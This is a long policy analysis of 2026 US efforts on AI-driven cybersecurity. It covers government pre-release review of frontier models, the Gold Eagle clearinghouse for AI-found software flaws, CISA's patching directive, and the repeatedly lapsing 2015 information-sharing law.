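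On 26 June, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to only a small group of partners. Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* quotes the company as saying that it had shown officials its plans and the model's abilities beforehand, that they had asked for a limited start, and that it had told them who the partners were. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called the limited release "bad news" and said the company had planned to release the model to everyone that day. OpenAI made the model generally available on 9 July, a day after Axios reported that the administration had given its approval.

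The partners' stage for GPT-5.6 thus lasted 13 days, less than half the length in the example above. Though only one case, it is the best public indication of how long such a stage might last when a developer is in a hurry. Partners can scan a lot of code in that time, but most operators can't install the resulting patches.

The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, calls these events a de facto licensing system and a stark contradiction of the order. *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation, reached much the same conclusion on the day OpenAI announced its preview. The government compelled Anthropic under a law that may not have allowed it, but only made a request to OpenAI. OpenAI could have refused, but it had just watched a competitor lose its best product for two weeks. Neither action violated the order's text, since the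 licensing clause limits only section 3, but both made it harder to believe that participation would stay voluntary.

### What followed the deadline

On 3 August a White House official said that the framework was finished by the deadline. Axios reported that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft, while Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework* reported that they and Meta had not yet seen the details. Presumably the companies had read only an early version. The administration went through the framework with them on 4 August, at a staff-level meeting that Microsoft, Nvidia and some smaller companies also attended.

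The same day, Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that the administration did not intend to publish the framework and would show it only to participating companies. The order requires secrecy for the benchmark but not for the framework. The official said that the framework's being unclassified does not oblige the government to "broadcast" it to everyone. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) reports that the framework was still unpublished in mid-October. Its list of unknowns includes which models the framework covers and whether it stops developers from sharing those models with foreign governments.

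Semafor expected the framework to resemble the evaluations already under way, which would make it largely an extension of CAISI's agreements. The framework probably allows some sharing abroad, because UK AISI tested GPT-6 Astra before its release in September. The government has not published a list of the developers that joined. Companies attended the August meeting to review the framework, so their attendance doesn't show that they agreed to use it. Neither the NSA nor any developer appears to have announced that a particular model is covered.

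GPT-6 Astra is the obvious candidate for designation by the NSA. OpenAI judged that the model had reached the "Critical" level for cybersecurity in its own safety framework, and released it in stages. Approved business users in its Daybreak programme got access first, on 3 September, and a version with more safeguards was to follow for paying ChatGPT users, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 astra model with cyber guardrails*. Neither version included the strongest cyber abilities. This staged release resembles the partner stage in the executive order, and officials may well have seen the model first. But OpenAI presented the precautions as its own, and Altman said only that the release had taken longer than the company had hoped. It is unclear whether the NSA has designated Astra or later models such as GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Mythos 5.2.

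Critics of the secrecy come from several political camps. The libertarian Cato Institute (2026) objected that outsiders would not learn the criteria, who the trusted partners were, or the reasons for any decision. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, reports that a coalition of groups from left and right wants the framework published and that the administration largely left open-source developers out of the preview. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private*, reports that smaller laboratories have also complained. Start-ups that have not read the rules cannot plan releases around them as their larger competitors can.

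Keeping the benchmark classified makes sense because it could show attackers which abilities the government finds hardest to defend against. Publishing the rules on confidentiality, how partners are chosen and how long each stage lasts would tell attackers very little, and it would let a regional hospital group or a water association find out whether it could apply to be a partner.

The public may also have less information about testing. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* cites a Wall Street Journal article, based on unnamed sources, which said officials told CAISI to pause public reports on its reviews while the administration implemented the order.

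### Why a developer would join, and what it risks

The order offers developers no money and sets no penalty for staying out, but lawyers advising them see other reasons to join. Morgan Lewis' *Executive Order Promotes Public-Private Cooperation on AI Innovation and Security* (2026) mentions credibility and access to trusted channels for releasing a model. Levi and colleagues warn that a developer that declines may be at a disadvantage when seeking government contracts or early access to other companies' models.

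Federal customers are clearly valuable to AI developers. OpenAI's *Expanding AI access and cyber defense* announced a September agreement with the General Services Administration, the government's purchasing agency. OpenAI agreed to waive a licence fee of $15 per user per month for federal, state, local and tribal governments and to charge them half price for usage. It evidently expects to benefit from the relationship later. The announcement does not tie the deal to the framework, but few suppliers would choose to antagonise a customer this large over 30 days of access.

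Developers gain less credibility from taking part while the framework is secret, because a hospital cannot give a developer credit for passing a review if it doesn't know what the review involved or whether it took place. Since June, their strongest motive has probably been fear of something worse. Altman's response to the delay of GPT-5.6 suggests that OpenAI complied reluctantly.

The risks depend a lot on terms that outsiders cannot read. An unreleased model is among a developer's most valuable secrets, and each additional person with access could leak it or have their account stolen by an intruder. The order lists confidentiality, insider risk and intellectual property as matters for the framework to cover, so the drafters at least understood the concern. It is a reasonable one, since several federal agencies disclosed break-ins in the autumn. Delay is a smaller risk now that the limit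 is 30 days, and a developer can use the time for its own final tests.

Informal pressure is harder to limit by contract. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Trump AI Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026) raises the question of whether officials might use the review period to impose "soft mandates" or extract concessions. Officials can also apply pressure through their say in choosing partners. Frazier and Rozenshtein acknowledge that this say lets the government pick winners and losers, and that a voluntary programme can become the template for a mandatory one. They still thought the threat justified accepting these drawbacks.

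Their main complaint was with how the administration made decisions. A draft that only invited companies to cooperate had collapsed after a few calls to the president, and there was no reliable process for settling such disagreements. They argued that without the order, the government would still intervene in AI, but through private channels and on terms that changed from case to case. The events of June supported their argument, even though Trump had signed the order by then. If Schneider's account is right, another call helped to take Fable 5 off the market. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* criticised that decision because it was not based on a formal test or an agreed threshold.

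The framework was meant to provide both, but in June it was too early to judge whether it did. Since August, no comparable emergency withdrawal of an American model by the government has become public. That may mean the framework is working, or only that developers have become more careful about what they release. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* describes a separate voluntary accord under which six companies are to hire outside auditors by the end of 2026. That accord concerns the companies' internal controls and does not determine who gets a model first.

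### Compulsory access in the European Union

The European Union requires developers to cooperate. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models, which include all frontier models. Article 92 of the Act lets it evaluate a model to check that the developer is following the rules or to investigate a serious risk across the Union. It can demand access to the model through the developer's programming interface, or to the source code. If a developer refuses, the Commission can fine it up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also ask a developer to restrict or withdraw a model, and can fine developers that don't comply.

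The European rules are much easier to look up. If training a model took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, the Act presumes that the model poses systemic risk, which brings extra duties. A developer can work out for itself whether its model crosses this threshold, argue that the model should be exempt, and challenge a fine in court. However, the threshold is crude because it measures computing effort rather than hacking ability, which is what operators need to worry about and what the NSA's benchmark measures.

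Compulsion also helps defenders only indirectly. The Commission can evaluate a model, but developers do not need its approval before release, and the Act does not give banks or utilities early access to models. A European waterworks benefits only if the threat of a fine makes developers build better safeguards. American operators might gain more from the voluntary route if the partners include the makers of the software they use and the early-access period lasts long enough for patches to reach them.

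Some American developers also want binding rules. On the day Trump signed the order, OpenAI called for mandatory CAISI testing of the most powerful models before release, along with independent audits. The Decoder's *Trump's new executive order wants AI companies to voluntarily submit models* suggests that this call may reflect both real concern and self-interest, because large companies can afford such reviews more easily than small ones, and the rules could shut cheap Chinese models out of the American market. The Center for American Progress wants Congress to let the president temporarily restrict a dangerous model, with public disclosure and court review.

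Such a law would probably have made the events of June less chaotic, because the Commerce Department would have had to publish its reasons and Anthropic could have challenged them in court. It would not by itself give CAISI or the NSA more people to run the tests. Developers would lose the freedom to decline, which has been worth less since June, and would get published rules in exchange.

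## Gold Eagle: a federal clearinghouse for software flaws found by AI

Executive Order 14409 also gave the Treasury 30 days to form a clearinghouse for software flaws. The White House announced it as Gold Eagle on 14 July 2026. Developers, banks, agencies and independent researchers now search much of the same code with similar models. The clearinghouse is supposed to collect their findings, sort them and get the most dangerous flaws fixed first. Software can do much of the sorting, but the fixes depend on the volunteers and companies that maintain the code, most of whom do not work for the clearinghouse.

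### Too many reports for the same people

If five security teams scan the same popular open-source library in the same week, they will probably find some of the same flaws. The maintainer, often a volunteer, then has to read five reports about the same flaw. Some other reports will describe flaws that don't exist. Open-source developers say AI-generated reports have overwhelmed them, according to Cybersecurity Dive, although some are startlingly accurate. The accurate reports create more work because someone has to write a fix.

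Google's threat intelligence group found that vulnerability disclosures doubled between January and July 2026, according to IT Brew's *How cybersecurity pros can handle a tide of AI-discovered vulnerabilities*. HackerOne, which runs programmes that pay researchers for reporting flaws, received 22% more reports in the third quarter than in the second, according to Ng's *AI is driving a flood of crypto bug reports*. HackerOne now uses AI agents to close obvious spam and duplicates. One cryptocurrency project makes researchers destroy a digital coin for each report they want considered for payment. Payment attracts speculative reports, so paid programmes probably get more of them than unpaid projects do.

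Duplicate scanning also wastes defenders' effort. If five teams search the same library, four of them could have been searching other libraries instead. One aim of Gold Eagle is to spread the search over more software, which the executive order calls "deconflicting" scans.

### Who runs the clearinghouse

The Treasury manages Gold Eagle. The order directed it to consult the national cyber director and the directors of the NSA and CISA, and to work with AI companies and infrastructure operators that volunteer. Large banks were among the first companies to use Claude Mythos, which partly explains why a finance ministry is in charge.

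CISA contributes its existing programme for coordinated vulnerability disclosure and published the guidance on how Gold Eagle works. The programme's main tool is VINCE, the Vulnerability Information and Coordination Environment, a web platform where the finder of a flaw, the software's maker and a coordinator can discuss the flaw confidentially. Some reports of the July announcement call it "VINTS". The CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) at Carnegie Mellon University built and runs VINCE. CERT/CC has coordinated disclosures since 1988 and moved from email to VINCE in 2020, according to K&L Gates' *GOLD EAGLE Takes Flight* (2026).

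The role of the Department of War (the Defense Department) is the least clear. The department helps run the clearinghouse and sponsors the Software Engineering Institute, the research centre that houses CERT/CC. It also includes the NSA, which the Treasury had to consult. The administration has not explained what the department's staff do with the reports.

It also has not named the companies that take part, though Anthropic has said it will take part. A White House official told reporters that the clearinghouse would use Mythos and other closed models to look for flaws, according to CyberScoop's *White House details ‘Gold Eagle’ clearinghouse for AI cyber threats*. Gold Eagle would therefore look for flaws itself as well as receive those that others find.

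### One report's route

Under CISA's guidance of 14 August, reports of software flaws found by AI go through Gold Eagle before they reach VINCE. Gold Eagle takes in the reports in bulk, checks them and removes duplicates, and those that qualify become cases in VINCE. Early accounts had described VINCE as the place where reports first arrive.

The imagined water utility's remote-access program lets a stranger log in without a password. Suppose the flaw is in an open-source login library that the program's maker built into it. A bank that uses the same library scans it with a model, finds the flaw and reports it to Gold Eagle.

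Software first compares the report with earlier ones. If three other companies have reported the login flaw, the maintainer should now receive one report instead of four. Analysts were already making such comparisons before Gold Eagle existed. *Insights into the CVD Process* (Bean, 2026) describes how the disclosure team at Idaho National Laboratory, which supports CISA, checks new reports against the public catalogue of flaws and its own old cases.

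Someone then has to confirm that the flaw is real, for example by sending the malformed login request to a test copy of the software. Jay Gazlay, who manages CISA's vulnerability work, said in October that he needs "to see proof" before he tells anyone to act, according to MeriTalk's *CISA Official*. At the launch, an official said that a team of engineers from industry and government would rank the flaws and help fix them. The administration has not disclosed the size of the team.

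CISA and CERT/CC already share a method for ranking flaws, Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization, which sorts them by urgency without giving them a numerical score. A flaw that lets anyone into a remote-access program should rank near the top.

Once the case is open in VINCE, an analyst puts the bank in touch with the library's maintainer. CERT/CC gives particular weight to flaws that affect several vendors, because a single finder would struggle to contact them all. This flaw qualifies because many products may contain the library. According to CISA's *Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Process*, the goal is for everyone involved to publish at the same time, so that users get clear instructions. The programme also covers industrial control systems and medical devices.

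The maintainer still has to write the patch, and the remote-access company has to build it into its own product. Gold Eagle is voluntary and cannot order either to do so. The day after the launch, CISA, the NSA and British, Dutch and Japanese agencies issued guidance on setting up disclosure programmes. Katie Moussouris, who co-wrote the international standards on the subject and runs Luta Security, objected in the company's essay *Gold Eagle* that the guidance leaves out the standard for investigating and fixing a reported flaw. A small software company could follow the guidance, receive the bank's report promptly and still have nobody assigned to deal with it.

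Finally, the utility's technician has to hear about the patch. WaterISAC takes part in Gold Eagle and promised to pass on information that water utilities can use, according to its *White House Launches Gold Eagle AI Clearinghouse for Cybersecurity Vulnerability Coordination* (2026). Its members can also apply to join Gold Eagle directly. But the notice may name only the login library, and the technician may not know that his program contains it. A similar problem slowed the response to the 2021 flaw in Log4j, an open-source logging tool. Few companies had documented which of their products used open-source code, and finding and fixing the affected software took months. Gazlay urged agencies to require a software bill of materials from their suppliers, listing each product's components, but a small utility has less power to insist on one.

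Two kinds of report do not go through this route. *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* (2026), a client alert from the law firm Wiley, quotes CISA guidance that people who find a flaw in the traditional way should continue to use VINCE directly. Reports of a break-in go through the existing channels for cyber incidents, so if the technician sees a stranger operating his pumps, he should call CISA or the FBI.

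### Why sorting does not clear the backlog

An example with invented figures shows how much a clearinghouse could help. Suppose a group of maintainers receives 1,000 reports a week, 30% are duplicates, 60% of the rest are valid, and the maintainers can fix 100 flaws a week.

| Step | Calculation | Left after this step | Can a clearinghouse speed it up? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reports arrive | | 1,000 | Yes, with one automated intake |
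| Remove duplicates | 1,000 × 0.30 = 300 removed | 700 | Yes |
| Remove invalid reports | 700 × 0.40 = 280 removed | 420 real flaws | Yes, though people still check the difficult cases |
| Fix flaws | 100 fixed | 320 added to the backlog | Only indirectly |

The backlog grows by 320 flaws a week and reaches 4,160 after 13 weeks. A clearinghouse that sorts perfectly removes 580 useless reports a week but none of the 420 real flaws.

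Filtering out invalid reports does save the maintainers time. If reading a report takes one hour and fixing a flaw takes eight, the maintainers in this example work 1,800 hours a week, spending 1,000 on reading and 800 on fixing 100 flaws. If they received only the 420 valid reports, they would have 1,380 hours left for fixing, enough for about 172 flaws. The same number of people would fix 72% more flaws, but the backlog would still grow by about 248 a week.

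The illustration assumes that maintainers fix about one real flaw in four, which is probably not too pessimistic. Anthropic's public count implies that between 22 May and 2 November the company reported about 149 open-source flaws a week and maintainers patched about 23 a week, or roughly one in seven.

Ranking flaws by urgency could help more than removing duplicates. If one in ten of the 420 real flaws each week were urgent, the maintainers could fix all 42 and some of the others. The backlog would still grow, but with less urgent flaws. Gazlay takes roughly this view and has said that "most vulnerabilities can be safely ignored".

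A flaw's importance can change. Gazlay also said his team had used a frontier model to turn a fairly minor flaw, which could only crash a program, into one that let an attacker run code on the machine. Attackers can also use AI to combine several small flaws to break into a system. When a stronger model comes out, analysts may therefore need to reassess flaws they safely ranked low in July, which is a large job with a backlog of thousands.

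### CISA's rules for deciding what to patch first

CISA's June 2026 directive applies the same idea of ranking to installing security updates, with a three-day deadline for the riskiest flaws. It combines and revises two older directives (CISA, 2026). The agency gave AI as one of its reasons, according to Inside Privacy's *CISA Releases Binding Operational Directive on Prioritizing Security Updates Based on Risk*.

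HSToday's *CISA Issues New Directive* lists the four criteria that agencies must use. Applied to the utility's login flaw, they become these questions:

- Can an outsider reach the login page from the internet?
- Does CISA's catalogue of known exploited vulnerabilities include the flaw?
- Can attackers automate the attack, so that they can hit many victims at once?
- How much control does an attacker gain after getting in?

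Moussouris argued that at least two of the four answers, and possibly three, depend on the organisation. The first clearly does, because one utility may leave its login page open to the internet while another puts it behind a private connection. The fourth depends on what the program controls, since a tank sensor is much less useful to an attacker than the pumps.

Gold Eagle can tell every operator that criminals are exploiting a flaw and that the attack is easy to automate, but its central ranking can't account for which pages a particular waterworks has left open. A more useful notice would give the technician the facts that apply to every operator, along with the one or two questions that only the technician can answer.

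The directive does not bind infrastructure operators, but agencies must review their contracts with companies that support or run their systems, according to *CISA Directive Highlights Risk-Based Vulnerability Management* (2026), another Wiley alert. Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs said that CISA's catalogue of exploited flaws has more than 1,600 entries and that agencies are missing the mandatory deadlines for fixing them, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *US Launches Gold Eagle to Coordinate AI-Driven Vulnerability Management*.

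### No published results

More than three months after Gold Eagle's launch, the administration does not appear to have published any results, such as how many reports had come in, how many were duplicates or how many had led to a patch. At the launch, the White House (2026) said that the clearinghouse had already begun to receive and prioritise flaws, but gave no numbers. On 28 October, Gazlay said that the platform was preparing to handle hundreds of thousands of cases and would use AI to sort them as they arrived.

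Moussouris had asked in July for a baseline, so that the public could compare what share of flaws were fixed, how long patches took and how often old flaws returned before and after the launch. Publishing these figures would not reveal any unfixed flaw. Anthropic publishes similar counts for Glasswing, and outsiders have used them to find mistakes. Without such figures, no one can tell whether Gold Eagle has protected anyone, and the longer the government waits, the harder it will be to reconstruct the baseline.

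### The experts' doubts and the administration's answers

In August, Cybersecurity Dive asked former officials and security specialists what they expected from the clearinghouse. Most were sceptical, though several thought it could help if it kept to a modest task.

The White House promised patching "at a speed and scale never seen before" and said Gold Eagle would ultimately ensure the security of the nation's software. The experts found this implausible. Moussouris pointed out that the government can coordinate only the people who join, while other researchers will go on scanning what they like and reporting directly to maintainers. She thought a more realistic goal was to keep government agencies from duplicating each other's scans. Dan Lorenc, who runs the software security company Chainguard, said few people would report to Gold Eagle first, but it would be useful for flaws that need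 national coordination.

They disagreed about checking reports. Moussouris thought it would be valuable to confirm flaws and remove duplicates before the reports reach maintainers. Lorenc said that concern about false reports was "probably a bit outdated", because organisations that use Mythos and similar models have become much better at telling real flaws from false ones. The high confirmation rate for Glasswing's findings supports his view for the strongest models, but it is weak evidence about reports from people who have weaker tools and spend less time checking their findings.

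CISA claims less for Gold Eagle than the White House does. According to ExecutiveGov's *CISA Unveils Gold Eagle for AI Vulnerability Reporting*, the agency said that Gold Eagle supplements the work of companies and researchers rather than replacing it. By saying so, CISA answers much of the criticism but also concedes that most flaws will never pass through the clearinghouse.

**The Treasury's lead.** Moussouris said that the Treasury lacks both the mission of coordinating disclosures and the relationships with researchers that CERT/CC and CISA have built over decades. Alex Stamos, the security chief at Corridor, would rather rebuild CISA, which Congress made responsible for spreading warnings about flaws. CISA said that it was helping to run the clearinghouse. If CISA and CERT/CC handle the daily work, the Treasury's inexperience may have little effect on individual reports, but the Treasury's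 lead could still affect priorities. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent's public justification was about protecting banks, and K&L Gates expects banks to be among the first organizations that Gold Eagle contacts, though they already have some of the largest security teams in the country.

**Capacity.** Moussouris also warned that CERT/CC does not have the money for enough analysts, so reports could wait for weeks or months. A spokesman for the Software Engineering Institute said automation and AI would analyse and rank the reports before they reached CERT/CC. That should give analysts less to read, but a person still has to persuade a reluctant vendor or settle a dispute about a publication date.

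The maintainers' capacity is a bigger problem. An official promised the administration would do everything it could to support open-source maintainers. But the White House said Gold Eagle relies on the federal government's "existing authorities and resources", which suggests that little new money will reach maintainers. Krell said coordination does not create engineers or the time to take equipment out of service. The administration does not appear to have answered this objection.

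A database of serious, unfixed flaws would be valuable to a foreign intelligence service. Moussouris called it a "bug jackpot" that would save spies from breaking into more than a thousand separate projects and companies. The danger grows with the backlog. If every unfixed flaw from the illustration stayed in the database, an intruder could steal descriptions of 4,160 flaws after 13 weeks, perhaps with proof that each can be exploited.

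Officials recognised at the launch that information could leak and said they were still building a system to share details of flaws without that risk, according to The Record's *Trump administration unveils AI-supported clearinghouse for cyber vulnerabilities*. VINCE relies on user accounts, access controls and encrypted web connections, which keep out strangers but give less protection if an intruder steals the account of someone with wide access. CISA's own record is also a concern, as Moussouris noted, because keys to some of its cloud systems had sat in a public code repository for six months.

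Anthropic already holds details of thousands of unpatched flaws, and large software makers keep their own lists, so this danger exists without Gold Eagle. But Gold Eagle's copy of the most serious flaws gives attackers one more place to look. The government could reduce the risk by deleting the working attack once the maintainer has it and keeping only enough detail to recognise duplicates, but it has not said whether it does.

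Federal agencies already use a formal procedure, the Vulnerabilities Equities Process, to decide whether to disclose a software flaw or keep it for use against adversaries. Its charter, covered in Defense Daily's *White House Releases Charter Detailing Software Vulnerability Disclosure Process*, put the National Security Council in charge. It is unclear from public statements about Gold Eagle whether this process applies to flaws that come through the clearinghouse, or whether the NSA can see them before the software's makers do.

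The legal structure gives companies some reason both to trust the system and to worry about it. As a federally funded research centre, the Software Engineering Institute must avoid conflicts of interest and generally may not compete with private companies, K&L Gates explains. But it must also fully disclose its affairs to its sponsor, the Department of War.

The government would struggle to keep a flaw secret if a bank had reported it, since the bank could tell the software's maker itself. Flaws that the government finds with its own scans are a greater concern, because nobody outside the government may know about them. A public rule requiring Gold Eagle to report every flaw it collects to the software's maker within a fixed number of days would resolve most of this concern.

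Companies may also stay away from the clearinghouse if they don't know what will happen to their reports. Shane Barney, a former security chief at a federal agency, said they may hesitate to report a flaw that has no fix yet, according to GovCIO Media & Research's *Gold Eagle Aims to Bring ‘Machine Speed’ to Cyber Defense*. He wanted clearer protection for companies that do. A 2015 law provides some protection, but it keeps expiring.

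### The Linux Foundation and other private efforts

Private groups had started several similar projects in the weeks before Gold Eagle's launch. The Linux Foundation, which supports many widely used open-source projects, created Akrites with backing from Anthropic, Microsoft and others. Akrites helps open-source projects find flaws and handle and disclose reports of them. Chainguard started Athena with Cisco, Cloudflare, JPMorgan Chase and other large companies. Athena coordinates findings of flaws in open-source software. IBM and Red Hat sell Lightwell, a service that supplies fixes.

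Stamos thought these efforts made a government clearinghouse unnecessary. Noah Ringler, who used to lead AI policy work at the Department of Homeland Security, asked why the government did not give more resources to the existing structures. The Linux Foundation has an advantage in dealing with maintainers because it already works with them. But the government knows more about which flaws foreign intelligence services are using and which sectors they are targeting, and it can reach operators through CISA and the ISACs. A sensible division would leave most open-source reports to Akrites and use Gold Eagle for flaws that threaten several sectors at once.

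No such division has been made public. A researcher who finds a flaw in a popular library could report it to the maintainer, Akrites, Athena or Gold Eagle. If the researcher reports it to two of them and they do not compare records, the result is another duplicate report. Lorenc hopes that the organisers will agree on a "flowchart about who you tell in what order".

IBM and Red Hat said in October that Lightwell had found and fixed more than 400 previously unknown flaws in popular Java libraries, according to FOSS Force's *Lightwell Finds and Fixes 400+ Previously Unknown Java Vulnerabilities* (2026). Three days earlier, the figure in the draft press release was 300. The companies counted the flaws themselves and did not say how severe they were. Lightwell also adapts fixes to older versions of a program, so that customers don't have to replace software that works. That would suit utilities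 with old equipment, but Lightwell is for large companies, and the reported fixes are for Java libraries, not for the C code common in industrial equipment.

Red Hat says it also offers suitable fixes to the original open-source projects. A maintainer who receives a finished fix has less to do than one who receives only a report, but still has to check that the fix works and doesn't break anything else. Moussouris wants governments to pay maintainers, consider making commercial software vendors liable for flaws, and require companies that profit from open-source libraries to help pay for their upkeep. Under the illustration's assumptions, stopping the backlog from growing would take about 50 more people fixing flaws full-time, even with perfect sorting.

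## The 2015 information-sharing law: legal protection that keeps expiring

A bank that reports a flaw to Gold Eagle admits to a weakness in software it uses. Its lawyers will want to know whether a customer could sue over the report, a regulator could use it against the bank, or a journalist could obtain it. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 settles most of these questions in the bank's favour. But Congress has let the law lapse twice since September 2025, and the latest extension runs only to 11 December 2026. The law also predates generative AI, so it is poorly suited to some of the information that AI developers have.

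### What the law protects

The law is in title 6 of the *United States Code* (U.S. Government Publishing Office, 2024) and covers two kinds of information. A cyber threat indicator is information needed to describe or identify a threat, such as a method of getting past a security control, the address of an attacker's server, or a vulnerability. A defensive measure is something that detects, prevents or reduces a threat, such as a patch or a rule that blocks malicious traffic. Companies, state and local governments and public utilities may share either kind with each other and with the federal government, but only for a "cybersecurity purpose", which the Heritage Foundation explains as protecting a computer system, or the information on it, from a threat or a vulnerability.

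Sharing is voluntary. The law protects companies from lawsuits over sharing that follows its rules, and competitors can exchange threat indicators without violating antitrust law. Agencies may not release the shared information in response to freedom of information requests, and companies keep trade secret protection and legal privilege for it. Regulators may use the information to write general security rules, but not to take action against a company's lawful activities.

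These protections come with conditions. Before sharing an indicator, a company must remove anything it knows to be personal information about a specific individual, unless it directly relates to a threat. To be shielded from lawsuits when sharing with the federal government, a company generally has to use the process set up by the Department of Homeland Security. A developer that instead calls the FBI or sends a file to the NSA still gets the confidentiality protections, but it may not get the shield against lawsuits.

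### Three things an AI developer might share

Suppose a developer bans a user who was trying to break into a water utility. The internet addresses the user connected from and the prompts that show how the attack worked are clearly threat indicators. The user's name, email address and payment details are less clear-cut, but the developer can share any it can tie directly to the attack, such as an email address used to send malicious files. It would struggle to justify sharing the whole chat history, which may include unrelated questions or personal records stolen from the victim. If the attacker used a stolen access key, the developer should normally remove the account holder's name.

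The 2015 law is especially useful for this kind of information because it overrides conflicting laws. The law firm Wiley called this override critical in *Congress Reauthorizes CISA 2015 Through September* (2026). Another federal statute restricts when many online services may give the government a customer's messages, and lawyers could argue about whether it applies to AI chatbots. A developer whose information qualifies under the 2015 law can share it without settling that question first.

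Merely breaking a consumer service's terms of use does not count as a threat under the law. This exception may matter for distillation attacks, such as DeepSeek's alleged copying of American models through mass queries. Michael Daniel, who leads the Cyber Threat Alliance, a group of companies that share threat intelligence, thinks the current definitions could cover much of what AI requires. But he wants Congress to add distillation attacks explicitly, according to Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026).

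The law most clearly protects sharing a newly found flaw in the utility's remote-access program. The statute lists vulnerabilities among the indicators, and its definition of an information system includes industrial control equipment. The developer can report the flaw to the program's maker, the utility or WaterISAC, and can share a patch as a defensive measure. But the law would not excuse the developer for finding the flaw by probing the utility's live system without permission. It also would not protect the utility if customers later sued because it had left a known flaw open for a year.

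Protection from lawsuits is slightly less certain for a company that reports the same flaw to Gold Eagle, because the Treasury manages Gold Eagle and the protection depends on Homeland Security's process. CISA, which is part of Homeland Security, helps run the Gold Eagle clearinghouse, and that may be enough. Wiley's *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* advises companies unsure of their coverage to consult lawyers, and suggests that the contract terms for taking part in Gold Eagle could provide protection instead.

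A test result on an unreleased model fits the law least well. Suppose a developer finds that its next model can complete a simulated attack on a company network in six of ten attempts. CAISI and power companies would want to know this, but the result describes what a model can do rather than an attack or a flaw in anyone's system. A lawyer could argue that it describes an attribute of a future threat, but that argument seems weak because the statute defines a threat as an action, and nobody has yet attacked anything with the model. No published legal opinion appears to address the question.

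Parts of a test can still qualify as indicators. If the model finds a flaw in real software, that flaw qualifies. The flaws that CAISI found in ChatGPT Agent very probably qualified too, because an attacker could have exploited them. Whether a jailbreak qualifies is arguable, because the statute covers ways of defeating a security control, but a model's refusals mainly protect other people's systems rather than the developer's own.

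A developer that wants to keep a capability score confidential therefore has to rely mostly on its agreement with CAISI and on ordinary trade-secret protection. This helps explain why Meserole of the Frontier Model Forum asked Congress for guidance on confidentiality. The agreement's one advantage over the 2015 law is that it does not expire when Congress misses a deadline.

### What competing developers may tell each other

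Meserole also asked about antitrust law, because the Forum's members compete for the same customers but have agreed to share information about threats and their own models. If Anthropic gives OpenAI the internet addresses and methods of an attacker it has banned, the 2015 law's antitrust exemption covers the exchange. OpenAI can then decide for itself whether to ban the attacker.

The exemption does not allow competitors to fix prices, divide up markets, organise boycotts, or swap customer lists and plans for future competition. Warning a competitor that a model due in March can break into hardened networks comes close to sharing a competitive plan, since it reveals the release date and a selling point. An agreement between developers to refuse a whole class of customers might look like a boycott, and so might an agreement to hold back their models until software makers had fixed the flaws,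 even though operators would benefit. Courts would not necessarily condemn such agreements, but the companies could not rely on this law as a defence.

### Privacy objections and the replies

Civil liberties groups opposed the bill in 2015. They objected that companies have to remove only information they know to be personal, that the government can pass indicators to the NSA and other agencies, and that officials may use those indicators to investigate some crimes unrelated to hacking. They also pointed out that the protection from lawsuits takes away a customer's main remedy if a company shares too much.

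Supporters reply that the agencies have followed the rules. In a July 2025 summary, the GAO noted that all seven responsible agencies had finished their privacy guidelines by 2018. It also cited a 2023 report by the intelligence community's inspector general, which found that agencies removed personal information before sharing. This is reasonably good evidence of compliance, but it does not address the objection that the rules themselves allow too much.

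AI makes that objection stronger because a chat log may contain medical questions, an employer's documents or a stolen customer database, whereas the address of an attacker's server reveals little about anyone. Developers can avoid most of the problem by sharing only the addresses, file fingerprints and attack methods found in a log, since defenders can rarely use the rest.

### Two lapses and a series of stopgaps

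Congress originally set the law to expire after ten years. That term ended on 30 September 2025, just before a government shutdown, and Congress had not passed a renewal. *Congress Has Let the Government's Cyber Info-Sharing Law Lapse Twice* (2026), an article on the small news site Bureaucracy Times, takes the dates of the two lapses from CISA's guidance.

| Period | Status of the law |
|---|---|
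| December 2015 to 30 September 2025 | In force for its original term |
| 1 October to 12 November 2025 | Lapsed during the shutdown |
| Mid-November 2025 to 30 January 2026 | Extended in the deal that reopened the government |
| 31 January to 3 February 2026 | Lapsed |
| February to 30 September 2026 | Extended in a spending act |
| 1 October to 11 December 2026 | Extended in a stopgap spending bill |

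Companies may still share information during a lapse, but the law protects only what they shared before it. Wiley describes the February extension as retroactive to 30 September 2025, which should cover much of what companies shared in the gaps. However, a company deciding in October 2025 whether to send a warning could not have known that Congress would restore the protections retroactively.

Anthropic began its ten-day investigation of the GTG-1002 espionage campaign in mid-September 2025, so it probably sent most of its warnings just before the law expired. If it had noticed the group three weeks later, the whole investigation would have fallen within the law's first lapse.

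### Whether companies shared less

Industry groups have mostly made predictions about the effects of a lapse. In July 2026 several associations told House leaders that another lapse would put the Gold Eagle clearinghouse "fundamentally at risk", according to Federal News Network's *CR extends cyber info sharing law through December* (2026). They said the administration had made clear that Gold Eagle depended on the law's protections. *America's AI Cyber Defense Gap Needs Congress to Act* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, argues that repeated stopgaps undermine the certainty that companies and government need. These arguments are plausible, but they do not show that anyone stopped sharing information.

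The limited evidence suggests that the lapses had a small effect. Computer Weekly's *US punts renewal of threat data sharing law to September* (2026) judged that the first lapse had a limited impact on sharing, though it gave no figures. Daniel told Roll Call that he had not seen "too much change" without a long-term extension. He is well placed to notice a change, but his members had already committed to sharing, so they are probably among the last companies to stop.

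Automated Indicator Sharing, the federal service for exchanging indicators between computers, had been losing users for years before the law first lapsed. The DHS Office of Inspector General (2025) reported in September 2025 that the number of participating organisations had fallen by 65% since its peak in 2020. The law was in force throughout that period, so legal protection alone evidently does not keep organisations in such a service. The figure measures users rather than indicators shared, and some users may have moved to other channels.

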